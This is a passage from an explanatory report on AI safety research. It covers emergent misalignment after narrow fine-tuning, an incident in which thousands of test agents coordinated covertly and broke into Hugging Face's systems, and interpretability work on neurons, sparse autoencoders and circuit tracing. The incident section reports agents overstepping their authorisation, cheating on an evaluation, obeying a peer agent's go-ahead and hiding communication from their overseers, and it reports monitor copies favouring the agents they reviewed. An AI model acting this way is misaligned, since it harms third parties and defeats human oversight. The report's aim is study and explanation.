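| Qwen3.5 | 88.8 | 83.5 | 53.5 |

Secure code also lowered the scores of the two Qwen models, so the bad examples don't account for all of their decline. The last two columns give a fairer comparison, and they differ by 21 to 52 points. None of the four models did detectably worse on a test of general knowledge after training on insecure code, so the training had not simply made them less capable overall.

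The size of the effect depends a lot on the model, the data and the questions. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) fine-tuned models on bad medical, financial and sports advice and sampled eight answers to each of 168 questions on other subjects. Between 27% and 35% of the answers were misaligned, so a tester who asked only a few questions might see nothing wrong. *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026) notes that such models can still refuse directly harmful requests, so asking for help with a crime might not expose the problem either.

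The evidence for broad misalignment is weaker when training is realistic. When Wang and colleagues fine-tuned models on data that people had written, broad misalignment appeared only if the fine-tuned model had become slightly incoherent or the original model was already slightly misaligned. They also examined a model that had learned to cheat on real coding tasks. It did not become broadly misaligned, but it did become more deceptive and more likely to sabotage oversight, apparently because it had been rewarded for cheating.

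Such broad effects are possible because examples about code correct the model only on code. Many settings of the weights would produce insecure programs, including some that leave the model's other behaviour normal and some that make it malicious in general. Training moves towards whichever setting is easiest to reach, and Costa and Vicente cite research suggesting that the broad change can be easier than the narrow one. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) varied the training schedule to try to prevent the broad change, but found no version that learned the narrow task equally well and stayed clearly better aligned. Wang and colleagues found features inside the model that represent villainous characters and become more active after the bad training.

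Wang and colleagues call the effect surprising because a person would describe the training task as writing insecure code and the result as "being generally evil", and the first description does not suggest the second. The designers knew every training example but not which other behaviours the model had linked to them.

Some of that knowledge may be available in advance. Zhang and colleagues report that a model's activations on a question, recorded before the narrow training, could predict how well aligned its answer to that question would be afterwards. This could help developers find out what else a planned change will affect, although the researchers already knew which side effect to look for.

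### Many copies at once

In July 2026, AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, though no person had told them to. They were taking a test at OpenAI called ExploitGym, in which each agent is given a piece of software with a known weakness and must use it to retrieve a secret string. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents and intended each to work alone.

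The main outside account is METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Two staff from METR, which evaluates AI systems, worked on the investigation at OpenAI for six days with a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation. They found that roughly 1,200 agents had discovered a way to leave messages for one another. Three hours after the first message on the main board, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. The agents posted more than 70,000 messages and files in about five days, and around 700 of them took part in the attack.

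The agents apparently wanted to pass the test. The ExploitGym paper estimates that 30% to 40% of the target programs cannot be broken in the intended way, and agents given impossible tasks looked for ways to cheat. They soon worked out the secret strings, but they had read the paper and concluded that a scoring program would also check how they had got their answers. METR judges that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how this scorer worked, not to steal answers. OpenAI's version of the test had no such check, so the agents could have submitted the strings and received full marks.

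In their written reasoning, the agents remarked many times that the attack was outside their task or unethical. Most agents on the board joined anyway because they expected the results to help the group, though a few agents refused to take part. Some participants gave up their own chance of passing to run experiments for the others. OpenAI describes one agent that hesitated to run code on Hugging Face's systems until another posted a go-ahead with a six-minute deadline, which the first treated as permission.

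Large numbers make rare behaviour likely among agents, just as they do among millions of daily requests. Suppose, for illustration, that one agent in 10,000 would find a hidden way to communicate. If 20,000 agents run at once, the chance that at least one finds the channel is

$$1 - 0.9999^{20{,}000} \approx 86\%$$

The calculation assumes the agents are independent, which stops being true as soon as one succeeds, because the others can read the message it left. Each new message also gives later arrivals more reason to stay. Testing agents one at a time would reveal very little about how they influence each other.

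METR based its account of the motive on what the agents wrote while they worked, which was far too much for three people to read. The investigators had copies of GPT-5.6 Sol do most of the reading, although other copies of that model had joined the attack. They say these assistants made errors and were often biased in favour of the agent they were reading about. The investigators could not question the unreleased research model that accounted for about 95% of the agents involved, and their inquiry did not cover how the behaviour arose in training. The broad scale of the incident is therefore more certain than the reasons for it.

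OpenAI had several warnings. An agent left the first known message for other agents on 12 May, during training. Later that month, an internal team noticed agents using the message board and reaching the internet without permission. Axios reports that on 27 June a security tool raised an alert that staff traced to the agents' messages, but the staff on call decided the test did not need to stop. In early July, the agents' activity knocked out the system they were using to communicate. OpenAI's security team rebuilt it, which happened to erase the messages, and the tests resumed. The people leading that response did not know how significant the messages were.

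OpenAI also had a way to tell which tasks might cause trouble, because its models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks in ExploitGym. Those tasks, 22% of the total, made up 93% of the tasks that agents later discussed on the board.

OpenAI suspects that training had rewarded some of the agents' cheating, and believes that the unauthorised messages began as a side effect of training other agents to work in teams. If so, the incident combined a badly measured goal with learned behaviour that carried over to situations where it wasn't wanted, and the number of agents made both problems worse.

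OpenAI already had much of the knowledge it needed, and none of that knowledge required looking inside a neural network. Somebody had to connect the impossible tasks, the earlier messages and the plan to run thousands of agents at once. OpenAI used software to monitor agents' written reasoning in many of its training runs, but not in these tests. It says its current monitor would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents got into Hugging Face, but it made that estimate already knowing what the monitor had to catch.

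## What single neurons and features represent

OpenAI could have caught the agents that attacked Hugging Face without looking inside a neural network, but other surprises leave traces there. Models that turned malicious after training on bad advice showed unusually strong activity in features for villainous characters. Researchers can notice such a change only if they know what a network's internal numbers represent. For years, most researchers thought single neurons were the wrong place to start looking for those meanings, even though they are the obvious place.

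### Neurons with several meanings

Some neurons are easy to interpret. Barez and colleagues describe work from the mid-2010s in which researchers inspected older language networks by hand and found neurons that tracked quotation marks, brackets and line length. If every neuron were like this, the first step in understanding a network would be to list what each one tracks.

The best-known counterexample comes from InceptionV1, an image-recognition network that Google built in 2014. In 2020 Chris Olah, Nick Cammarata and colleagues described a neuron in it that responded to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. They called such neurons polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several things that seem unrelated. Language models have them too. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes one that responded to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests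 and Korean text.

If a neuron responds to both cats and cars, labeling it "cat or car" doesn't help a researcher much. When the neuron is active, she can't tell which of the two the network has detected. If a later neuron has a large weight on this one, she can't tell whether it uses the information about cats or about cars. And if she switches the neuron off to remove the information about one, she also damages the information about the other.

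### More features than neurons

In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) studied a possible cause of single neurons responding to unrelated inputs, using networks small enough to understand completely. A feature is a property of the input that a network represents, and researchers often model it as a direction in the network's activations. The superposition hypothesis holds that a network stores more features than it has neurons by letting these directions overlap.

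Two neurons are enough to see how this works. Their activations are two numbers, so they mark a point on a plane. Two features fit at right angles without disturbing each other. Five features, spaced evenly like the spokes of a wheel, sit 72 degrees apart. To read a feature, the network measures how far the point lies along that feature's direction. If one feature is active at strength 1, the reading along its own direction is 1, and the readings along the others are

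$$\cos 72^\circ \approx 0.31 \quad\text{and}\quad \cos 144^\circ \approx -0.81$$

The two nearest features each give a false reading of 0.31, and the two furthest each give −0.81. An ordinary neuron can remove these errors by subtracting 0.31 from each reading and replacing any negative result with zero. This leaves only the true feature, at 0.69, which a later layer can scale back up.

This fails when several features are active together. If the spokes are numbered 1 to 5 and features 1 and 3 are both present, each partly cancels the other and reads only 0.19, while feature 2, which lies between them and is absent, reads 0.62. After the subtraction, only feature 2 is left. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let's Try To Understand AI Monosemanticity* gives a similar example, in which a network that represents both "dog" and "heart" at once might treat the result as "apple".

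Such collisions matter little if each feature is rare. If each of the five is present in 1% of inputs, independently of the others, two or more coincide in about one input in a thousand, compared with almost half of inputs if each is present in 30%. Elhage and colleagues found that a small network with room for two features kept only the two most useful when features were common, but represented all five when they were rare. Large networks have far more room, because two random directions among 4,096 neurons typically overlap by only about 0.016.

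Superposition would explain polysemantic neurons. If spoke 1 points along the first neuron's axis, that neuron responds to feature 1 and, more weakly, to the features on either side of it, and these three features may be unrelated. But polysemantic neurons don't prove superposition, as *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* points out. If two features are at right angles to each other and 45 degrees from the axes of two neurons, both neurons respond to both features, even though there are no more features than neurons. The small networks show only that training can produce superposition when features are rare, not how much of it there is in InceptionV1 or Claude.

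### Sparse autoencoders

If a network does store features as overlapping directions, a researcher could try to recover the directions and read those instead of the neurons. The standard tool for this is the sparse autoencoder, a second network trained to rewrite activations as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary. An encoder turns a list of activations $x$ into a much longer list of feature strengths $f$. A decoder then multiplies each feature's direction by its strength and adds up the results, which gives a reconstruction $\hat{x}$:

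$$f = \text{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,f + b_{\text{dec}}$$

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The columns of $W_{\text{dec}}$ are the features' directions. Training adjusts all the weights to make this loss small:

$$L = \|x - \hat{x}\|^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i$$

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is a sparsity penalty on the total strength of the active features, weighted by $\lambda$, which the researcher chooses.

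The five spokes show why the loss needs a penalty. Suppose the activations point along spoke 1 with strength 1. Feature 1 at strength 1 reconstructs them with zero error, but so do features 2 and 5 together, each at strength 1.62. The penalty is $\lambda$ for the first description and $3.24\lambda$ for the second, so training settles on the single feature.

Bricken and colleagues tried this on a one-layer transformer with 512 neurons. Their main dictionary had 4,096 features, including one for Arabic script and one for DNA sequences. In a blind comparison, the features were much easier to interpret than the neurons. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* used the same approach around the same time.

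In May 2024 Anthropic extended the method to Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model, with dictionaries of up to 34 million features. One feature activated on mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and on photographs of it. Others related to software bugs, flattery and deception. Anthropic warned against reading too much into the deception features, because a model can have a feature for lying without telling lies. For example, it needs the concept to process a story about a liar.

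### Why the enthusiasm faded

For about two years many researchers treated sparse autoencoders as the future of the field. Then the problems accumulated.

One limitation of sparse autoencoders is that they never reconstruct activations exactly, partly because of the sparsity penalty. Suppose a feature's true strength is 1 and the autoencoder gives it strength $f$. The loss is $(1-f)^2 + \lambda f$, which is smallest at $f = 1 - \lambda/2$. With $\lambda = 0.2$, the autoencoder understates the feature as 0.9. Later designs reduce this bias, but some information is still lost, and researchers can't use the learned features to work out what it did. When OpenAI ran GPT-4 on reconstructed activations in 2024, GPT-4 performed about as well as a model trained with a tenth of the computing power.

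The features in a dictionary also depend on its size. In Bricken and colleagues' smallest dictionary, a single feature covered base64, a way of writing data as strings of letters and digits. In a larger one, it had split into three features, for letters, for digits, and for strings that encode ordinary text. This might be harmless if the larger dictionary is just showing finer detail. A related fault called absorption is worse. A feature for "words starting with S" may fail to respond to "short" because another feature, for the word "short" itself, responds instead. The first feature fits its label in most examples but misses cases that nobody would expect it to miss.

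Training the same autoencoder twice can produce different features. In 2025, Gonçalo Paulo and Nora Belrose trained several autoencoders on the same data from Llama 3 8B, changing only the random starting weights, and found that about 30% of the features recurred. The training loss does little to prevent these differences. If an autoencoder learns two copies of a feature, using each at half strength gives exactly the same loss as using one at full strength. It is hard to argue that the network really uses a feature that disappears when the autoencoder starts from different random weights.

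Another check was to train sparse autoencoders on language models whose weights were still random. These models had learned nothing, yet their features got scores similar to those from trained models on common automatic measures of interpretability. One possible reason is that text itself has a lot of structure. A random network still turns the word "John" into a distinctive set of numbers, so an autoencoder can find a "John" feature without any learned computation behind it. The same research found that some features in trained models clearly do reflect learned computation, but a high score isn't enough to identify them, which undermines a lot of the early evidence.

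Features also turned out to be vaguer than their labels. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let's Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques* mentions a feature from the early work that seemed to mean "God". Such a feature might respond to anything loosely religious or awe-inspiring, or to text with no logical connection to God.

Sparse autoencoder features have done worse than simpler methods in some practical tests. In 2025, Google DeepMind researchers compared classifiers built on these features with an ordinary probe, a simple classifier trained directly on the network's activations, at detecting harmful requests. The probe was nearly perfect, even on kinds of requests that were not in its training data, while the feature-based classifiers did clearly worse on those. DeepMind had already spent more than a fifth of the computing power used to train GPT-3 on Gemma Scope, its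 public collection of sparse autoencoders, but its researchers gave the method a lower priority after these results. Simple methods also beat sparse autoencoders at steering models on the AxBench benchmark.

The DeepMind result counts less against dictionaries than it seems to, because it compared them with probes at detecting harmful requests, a known problem with plenty of labelled examples, which suits a probe. Dictionaries were originally attractive because they might reveal things nobody had thought to look for, and the comparison didn't measure that. But if a dictionary changes between training runs and leaves things out, finding nothing bad in it is weak evidence that nothing bad is in the model.

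### A second look at the cat and car neuron

Researchers used sparse autoencoders to work around polysemantic neurons. Cammarata, who helped make those neurons famous, now thinks they were much less of a problem than they seemed. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, published on 15 October 2026, he wrote that he had misread the cat and car neuron, which he now describes as a detector of V shapes. A cat's pointed face and the front of a car seen at an angle both have this shape.

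HeadTopics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions* adds that the neuron responds to the corner of a pool table and the nose of a bullet train, and that round shapes suppress it. Cammarata said he spotted the pattern in about five seconds, after studying the model for thousands of hours. A 30 October revision of the essay clarifies that the neuron still detects cats and cars, which have the V shape in common.

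Almost any two objects share some property, so it is easy to find one after the fact. The V-shape explanation is more convincing because it predicts that a fox should activate the neuron and a round-faced dog should not. According to the Hindustan Times, foxes do activate it, and a dobermann's muzzle and a snail's shell do not. Cammarata also reports more than a hundred other neurons in InceptionV1 that detect a pose shared by cars, dogs and other objects.

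Almost none of the neurons in InceptionV1's last layer had been easy to interpret, and researchers had blamed superposition. Cammarata blames poor architecture, made worse by weak tools for looking at neurons. He finds that 99% to 100% of the last layer's neurons are easy to interpret when the network uses design improvements that other engineers had introduced to help deep layers learn, with the same model size and training data. If others can reproduce this, it is strong evidence that superposition caused by a shortage of neurons was not the problem in InceptionV1, because such superposition should not disappear when the number of neurons stays the same.

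Cammarata proposes an alternative to superposition that he calls recursive generalisation, in which a neuron starts with one pattern, expands to cover something close to it, and then expands again from there. His example is a language neuron that detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the first and last would call the neuron polysemantic. The newsletter thezvi quotes another of his cases, a neuron that responded mostly to "pr" but also to some web addresses in base64 and some Bengali. He thought he had finally found an arbitrary mixture, until he decoded the addresses and found words with "pr" in them. The Bengali had a similar explanation.

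These neurons matter because the two theories imply different amounts of work for anyone trying to interpret a network. Under superposition, we learn almost nothing from what a neuron groups together, since many other groupings would have worked just as well. Under recursive generalisation, the grouping is a clue to how those things are connected. Cammarata writes that polysemanticity is "often more a claim about the observer than the neuron". That may be true, but it also makes the theory harder to disprove, because anyone can explain away a neuron that still looks mixed by saying that nobody has found the connection yet.

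For language models, Cammarata gives preliminary estimates from Qwen3-32B, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba. They apply to "neuron poles" and need some explanation. A neuron in most current language models computes two weighted sums, a gate $g$ and a value $v$, and multiplies them after passing the gate through a smooth relative of ReLU called SiLU:

$$a = \text{SiLU}(g) \times v$$

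If the gate is 3 and the value is 2, the activation is about 5.7. If the value is −2, it is about −5.7. A positive activation adds the neuron's output direction to the residual stream, and a negative one subtracts it. The positive and negative sides are the neuron's two poles, and they can have different functions.

Cammarata estimates that about 90% of poles in Qwen3-32B have one main job, often with small related offshoots. Another 7% or so have two related jobs, and 2% to 4% remain unexplained. He reports similar results for models with up to trillions of parameters, including Kimi K3.

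Even if the essay is right about all this, a network with readable neurons can still pass information between them in superposition. Each layer of Qwen3-32B, for example, has 25,600 neurons, which all write to a residual stream only 5,120 numbers wide. If those neurons have thousands of different functions, their output directions must overlap in the stream.

### Why 1.7% and 90% are not like for like

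In 2023, while at OpenAI, Cammarata worked on a project that interpreted only 1.7% of the neurons in GPT-2 XL, an early language model. It is not fair to compare this with the 90% figure from three years later, as thezvi warns, and most of the difference may come from what people were counting.

OpenAI's *Language models can explain neurons in language models* used GPT-4 to explain individual neurons. GPT-4 was given text that activated a neuron and wrote a short explanation. It then used only that explanation to predict how active the neuron would be on each word-piece, and the explanation was scored on how well the predictions matched the real activations. Of the model's 307,200 neurons, 5,203, or 1.7%, had explanations that scored above 0.7. When the researchers scored explanations only on randomly chosen passages, leaving out those that activated the neuron most, just 732 neurons, or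 0.2%, had explanations above that threshold.

A neuron could fail this test even if it had one main function. GPT-4 wrote worse explanations than people did, so it could have missed something simple. The test also required using the explanation to predict how strongly the neuron would respond, and a person can recognize a neuron's main function without being able to predict its activations.

Less demanding tests gave much higher figures even then. *Anthropic's SoLU (Softmax Linear Unit)*, a summary of research from 2022, reports that a person could quickly find a clear hypothesis for 35% of the neurons in an ordinary language model. The share rose to 60% when Anthropic changed the function inside the neurons. The change may have made some other features harder to find, which is a reason to be cautious about any design that seems to make a network easier to understand.

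| Result | Model | Unit | What counted as success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7% (2023) | GPT-2 XL | Neuron | GPT-4's explanation predicted activations with a score above 0.7 |
| 35% (2022) | Anthropic's ordinary model | Neuron | A person quickly found a clear hypothesis |
| About 70% (2026) | GPT-2 XL | Neuron | One main meaning, in a random sample of 500 |
| About 90% (2026) | Qwen3-32B | Pole | One main job, perhaps with related offshoots |

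Counting poles instead of neurons also raises the figure. A neuron with one job on its positive side and an unrelated job on its negative side counts as two poles with one job each. That may be the right way to describe what the neuron does, but the 2023 project did not count this way.

The best comparison is within GPT-2 XL, where Cammarata, using modern AI tools, now places about 70% of a random sample of 500 neurons in the "one main meaning" group. The margin of error is about four percentage points, so chance can't explain a rise from 1.7%. Better tools and the looser standard probably each explain part of the rise, but determining how much each contributed would require applying one standard to both sets of explanations.

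### How loose is too loose

Readers disagreed about how important the essay was. An OpenAI employee who posts as roon wrote that it might be remembered as a major moment in scientific history. thezvi quotes an observer who noticed that people outside interpretability were ecstatic, while interpretability researchers mostly thought it was fine. Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, called it interesting but "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability", according to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'*. His own group published the negative results on sparse autoencoders, so he is hardly defending them.

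Nanda objects that the essay defines a neuron with a single meaning too loosely, and that several of its examples still look polysemantic to him. The "do it yourself" neuron responds both to the letters "iy" and to phrases about home repairs. Its history explains why, but a researcher who sees the neuron active still has to work out which of the two the text contained. For someone monitoring a model, this ambiguity is the same whether or not the two meanings are related.

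The number of meanings a neuron has also depends on how they are counted. *NeuronScope* (2026) uses several AI agents to break a neuron's behaviour into separate conditions, then groups similar ones. Before refinement, it found about five groups per neuron in one layer of Llama 3.1 8B. The same neuron might have one group for causation and another for prepositions. Cammarata might well describe that neuron as having one main function with offshoots. Both counts are valid, so a percentage of "clean" neurons means little without a test of what the descriptions can predict.

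Cammarata called his essay a working hypothesis and promised a technical paper. That paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), appeared on 10 November and argues that neurons are sparse, concisely describable and predictable. This is a better kind of claim than the essay's because other people can check it. The paper tests descriptions by detection, by simulating a neuron's activations, and by writing new inputs from the description. It also compares neurons with random directions, which guards against the mistake that the random-weight models exposed. It allows for several "modes" per neuron. For example, one neuron is mostly about Colorado but has a rare second mode for tornadoes.

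Cammarata is one of the paper's five authors, all from Goodfire, so the paper is not independent confirmation. Goodfire also has a financial interest in positive findings about interpretability. SVDaily's *AI Research Lab Goodfire Scores $125 Million* (2026) reports that investors valued the company at $1.25 billion in February, based on its plan to make AI something people can understand, debug and design like written software. This interest doesn't make the findings wrong, but it is a reason to give more weight to results from elsewhere.

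Some of those results support the same conclusion. Months before the essay, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that neurons form as sparse a set of features as sparse autoencoders produce. Researchers can therefore trace a behaviour to a comparably small number of units without training a second network. That removes one argument for sparse autoencoders, but a short list of neurons is only useful if people can also tell what the neurons do.

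In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) studied what neurons contribute to a model's output, whereas most earlier work had studied what activates them. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B activates for two otherwise unrelated subjects, the password-cracking program John the Ripper and John, the author of the fourth Gospel. In both cases, it contributes the name "John" to the output. An existing automatic description of what activates the neuron does not mention John.

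Researchers found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. A neuron could still contribute unrelated concepts at different times, but the finding weakens the old worry that a single activation is hopelessly ambiguous. A neuron's output also keeps roughly the same meaning across most layers, so researchers may not need a new dictionary for each layer. Facts were spread over many neurons, and it usually took changes to many of them to make the model get a fact wrong, but the neurons involved generally represented related concepts.

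Even a perfect dictionary would leave gaps that matter for safety. Qwen3-32B has 64 layers, with about 1.6 million neurons and 3.3 million poles in total. If 2% to 4% of the poles are unexplained, that leaves about 65,000 to 130,000. Most are probably harmless, but nobody knows how many it would take to hold a hidden fault, and a fault introduced by an attacker or an unlucky training run could be in the poles that people can't read.

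Cammarata thinks the gaps will shrink faster than this suggests. He compares the work to a crossword, in which every solved clue constrains the rest, and argues that mapping the whole network may be easier than extracting a vague concept such as deception from unknown neurons. He writes that deceptive behaviour probably has several smaller components, and that researchers would have to look inside the network to learn what they are. This is the most attractive part of his case for anyone who wants to find unsuspected faults, though he says it is also the most speculative.

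Nanda's other objection applies even to neurons whose meaning everyone agrees on. He worries that people may understand some of what a neuron does but be unable to guarantee that they understand all of it, because its effect depends on what else is active. In his deliberately silly example, a neuron for pointed objects could be part of a plan to take over the world when it fires together with a neuron for socks. The plan would be missing from the descriptions of both neurons, even though each description was correct. GPT-2 XL alone has about 47 billion possible pairs of neurons, not counting groups of three or the attention layers, which have no neurons of this kind.

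## How the parts combine into a computation

Nanda's worry, that neurons can do something together that none of their descriptions mentions, applies even to a tiny network. Suppose a network has two inputs, each on (1) or off (0), and two neurons. Neuron A's activation is the number of inputs that are on. Neuron B's activation is 1 when both are on and 0 otherwise. A later neuron might compute A − B, which is 1 when at least one input is on, or A − 2B, which is 1 when exactly one is on. Someone with perfect descriptions of A and B still wouldn't know which, because the two computations differ only in the weight on B.

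A circuit is a set of connected features or components that together carry out an identifiable computation. Researchers could find the circuit in this network by reading its weights. In a language model, each component can influence thousands of others, so they usually need experiments as well.

### Activation patching

The basic experiment is activation patching. A researcher runs a network on one input, replaces one activation with the value it had on a different input, and observes how the output changes.

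*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment on Claude 3.5 Haiku, a lightweight model from Anthropic. When asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the model output "Austin". It might have first identified the state as Texas, or it might have memorised a similar sentence. The researchers suppressed the features for Texas and switched on features for California, which they had found using a prompt about Oakland. The model then output "Sacramento".

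This result supports only the claim that, on that prompt, the features carried information about the state and later parts of the model used it to choose a capital. It doesn't rule out other routes to the answer, and Lindsey and colleagues found a shortcut from Dallas to Austin working alongside the two-step route. The experiment also can't show what the same features do on other prompts.

A patch that changes nothing is harder to interpret. If either of two components is enough to produce the right answer, patching one has no effect because the other still produces it, so each looks useless when tested alone. If both are required, patching either one makes the answer wrong, so each looks 100% responsible. Researchers therefore can't add up the effects of single patches to measure each component's contribution.

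The result also depends on the replacement value. Researchers often set an activation to zero or to its average, which they call ablation, but this can put the network in a state that no real input would produce. A value from a similar prompt is more realistic, but it only tests what differs between the two prompts. Comparing a prompt about Dallas with one about Oakland would miss the components that recognise a question about capitals, because they do the same thing in both cases.

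### A network that adds on a circle

Researchers have explained a few small networks almost completely. The best-known example is in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, for which Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer to add two whole numbers from 0 to 112 and give the remainder after dividing by 113. For example, 100 + 50 is 150, so the answer is 37. Clocks work the same way with 12, so five hours after nine o'clock is two o'clock. Training used 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs, and the network learned to answer nearly all the others correctly.

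Nobody told it how to add. It learned to place each number $a$ on a circle, at an angle $wa$, and to represent it by the coordinates $\cos(wa)$ and $\sin(wa)$. Here $w = 2\pi k/113$, and $k$ is a whole number that fixes how far apart neighbouring numbers are. The attention and MLP layers then combine the coordinates of the two inputs, using identities from school trigonometry:

$$\cos(w(a+b)) = \cos(wa)\cos(wb) - \sin(wa)\sin(wb)$$
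$$\sin(w(a+b)) = \sin(wa)\cos(wb) + \cos(wa)\sin(wb)$$

This amounts to adding the two angles. With $k = 1$, each step around the circle is about 3.19 degrees, so 100 is at 318.6 degrees and 50 is at 159.3. Their sum is 477.9 degrees, which is one full turn plus 117.9 degrees, the position of 37. The network doesn't need a separate step to subtract 113, because a full turn around the circle does that automatically.

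Finally, the network gives every possible answer $c$ a score:

$$\cos(w(a+b-c)) = \cos(w(a+b))\cos(wc) + \sin(w(a+b))\sin(wc)$$

The score reaches its maximum of 1 when $c$ is the right answer. The values $\cos(wc)$ and $\sin(wc)$ are fixed for each $c$, so the network can store them in its output weights. This step therefore needs only multiplication by weights and addition.

The network adds up the scores from five circles, with $k$ equal to 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52, because a single circle gives some wrong answers almost the same score as the right one. With $k = 1$, an answer that is off by one scores 0.998. With $k = 14$, that answer scores only 0.71, but one that is off by eight scores 0.998, because eight steps come very close to a full turn. The scores from the other circles bring that answer's total down. If all five circles counted equally, the right answer would score 5 and no wrong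 answer would score more than about 2.6.

Nanda and colleagues first noticed regular waves in the weights and activations. A sum of the five cosine scores accounted for 95% of the variation in the network's outputs. A good fit could still miss what the network depends on, so they also changed the network and measured its error:

| Change to the network | Result |
|---|---|
| Replace the activations of 433 of the 512 neurons with simple formulas in sines and cosines | Error rose 3%, with no change in accuracy |
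| Remove any one of the five frequencies from the output | Error rose significantly |
| Remove everything except the five frequencies from the output | Error fell 70% |
| Remove the ten directions that carry the sines and cosines from the MLP's activations | Worse than giving every answer equal probability |

The original error was tiny, so raising it by 3% or cutting it by 70% makes little practical difference. The stronger evidence is that the network works with only what the explanation includes and fails without it.

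The explanation also helps with abilities that seem to arrive suddenly. This network memorised its training examples early, but its accuracy on new pairs rose sharply only after about 10,000 passes through the data. Researchers call this delayed jump grokking. Nanda and colleagues tracked how well the network did with only the five frequencies and how much worse it did without them. They found that the circuit had been forming since about pass 1,400, and that the jump came much later, when training removed the memorised answers.

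An internal measurement can therefore reveal a new ability before any test does. But Nanda and colleagues could design this measurement only because they had already worked out how the fully trained network operated, and they say they have no general way to predict when a new ability will suddenly appear.

### The same task by another method

There is some evidence that different networks learn this task the same way, which would save a lot of work if it were true of all of them. *Low Rank and Sparse Fourier Structure in Recurrent Networks* (2025) reports that a recurrent network, an older design that processes its inputs one at a time, also learns to add with sines and cosines.

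But Ziqian Zhong and colleagues showed in *The Clock and the Pizza* (2023) that networks can use the same circles differently. They called the method of adding angles the Clock. Some of their transformers instead used a method they called the Pizza, which starts by averaging the two points:

$$\frac{\cos(wa)+\cos(wb)}{2} = \cos\!\left(\frac{w(a-b)}{2}\right)\cos\!\left(\frac{w(a+b)}{2}\right)$$

The same formula holds for the sines, with $\sin(w(a+b)/2)$ as the last factor. The average is the midpoint of a straight line between the two numbers. Its direction from the centre gives their sum, and its distance from the centre depends on their difference, $a-b$. If the numbers are nearly opposite each other on the circle, the midpoint is close to the centre and its direction is hard to read. A Pizza network, unlike a Clock network, therefore gets a weak signal from that circle and has to rely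 on the others.

Both kinds of network represent numbers as points on circles, and both can learn to answer correctly. A researcher who found only the circles wouldn't know which pairs of numbers the network had trouble with. Small changes in design, such as how freely the network can use attention, can affect which method it learns.

### Tracing circuits in a language model

Modular addition has so few possible inputs that Nanda and colleagues could check them all, and they knew what a good solution should look like. Neither is true of most tasks a language model performs. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) introduces a method for mapping the steps a larger model takes from one prompt to one word of output. The map is called an attribution graph.

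Researchers first train a stand-in for the model's MLP layers, called a cross-layer transcoder. Like a sparse autoencoder, it uses a large dictionary of features, but it learns to predict the MLP layers' output from their input. Each feature reads the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the MLP output of that layer and every later one. Substituting the transcoder for the model's MLPs produces a replacement model.

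On an 18-layer test model, the replacement's most likely next word-piece matched the original's only about half the time, on prompts that excluded the easiest cases. To study a particular prompt, Ameisen and colleagues therefore add terms that correct the replacement's errors at every layer. They also freeze the attention patterns, which determine where the model moves information from, at their values in the original. The corrected replacement gives exactly the same output as the original on that prompt, but it may compute that output differently.

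Freezing these parts makes the direct influence of one feature on another simple to calculate:

$$A_{s \to t} = a_s \, w_{s \to t}$$

Here $a_s$ is the strength of the earlier feature and $w_{s \to t}$ is the weight connecting it to the later one. If a "Texas" feature had strength 2 and a weight of 0.5 to a "say Austin" feature, it would contribute 1 to that feature's input. In the graph, each feature is a point and each contribution is an arrow.

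Even a short prompt can produce millions of arrows. A program removes the least influential points, typically keeping a tenth of all the points and about 80% of the explained behaviour. Researchers then label the remaining features and group similar ones by hand. The finished graph is a hypothesis, which they test by suppressing or swapping features in the original model, as in the Dallas experiment.

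### How Claude adds 36 and 59

Lindsey and colleagues applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, using a transcoder with 30 million features. When the model added 36 and 59, the graph showed two main parallel routes. One estimated the size of the answer, combining "something near 36" and "something near 60" into "the sum is near 92". The other worked out the last digit exactly, using a feature for adding a number that ends in 6 to one that ends in 9. Together they gave the model's answer, 95, which is near 92 and ends in 5.

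The feature for 6 and 9 works like an entry in a memorised table of sums. Ameisen and colleagues explain why the model needs such a step. A feature becomes active when the sum of its inputs passes a threshold. If $s(x, y)$ is the total input that a feature gets from the digits $x$ and $y$, then

$$s(1,4) + s(2,3) = s(1,3) + s(2,4)$$

because both sides add up the same four contributions. Count the threshold as part of $s$, so that a positive $s$ means the feature is active. A feature for "the sum is 5" would need both terms on the left to be positive. But then at least one term on the right must be positive too, so the feature would also respond to a sum of 4 or 6. The model gets around this by recognising particular pairs of digits first and combining the results afterwards.

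When Ameisen and colleagues suppressed the features for a number ending in 6, the model answered 98. This fits the graph, because the size estimate was intact and 9 + 9 ends in 8. But when they suppressed the features for a number ending in 9, it answered 91, although 6 + 6 ends in 2. They warn against reading too much into the exact digits.

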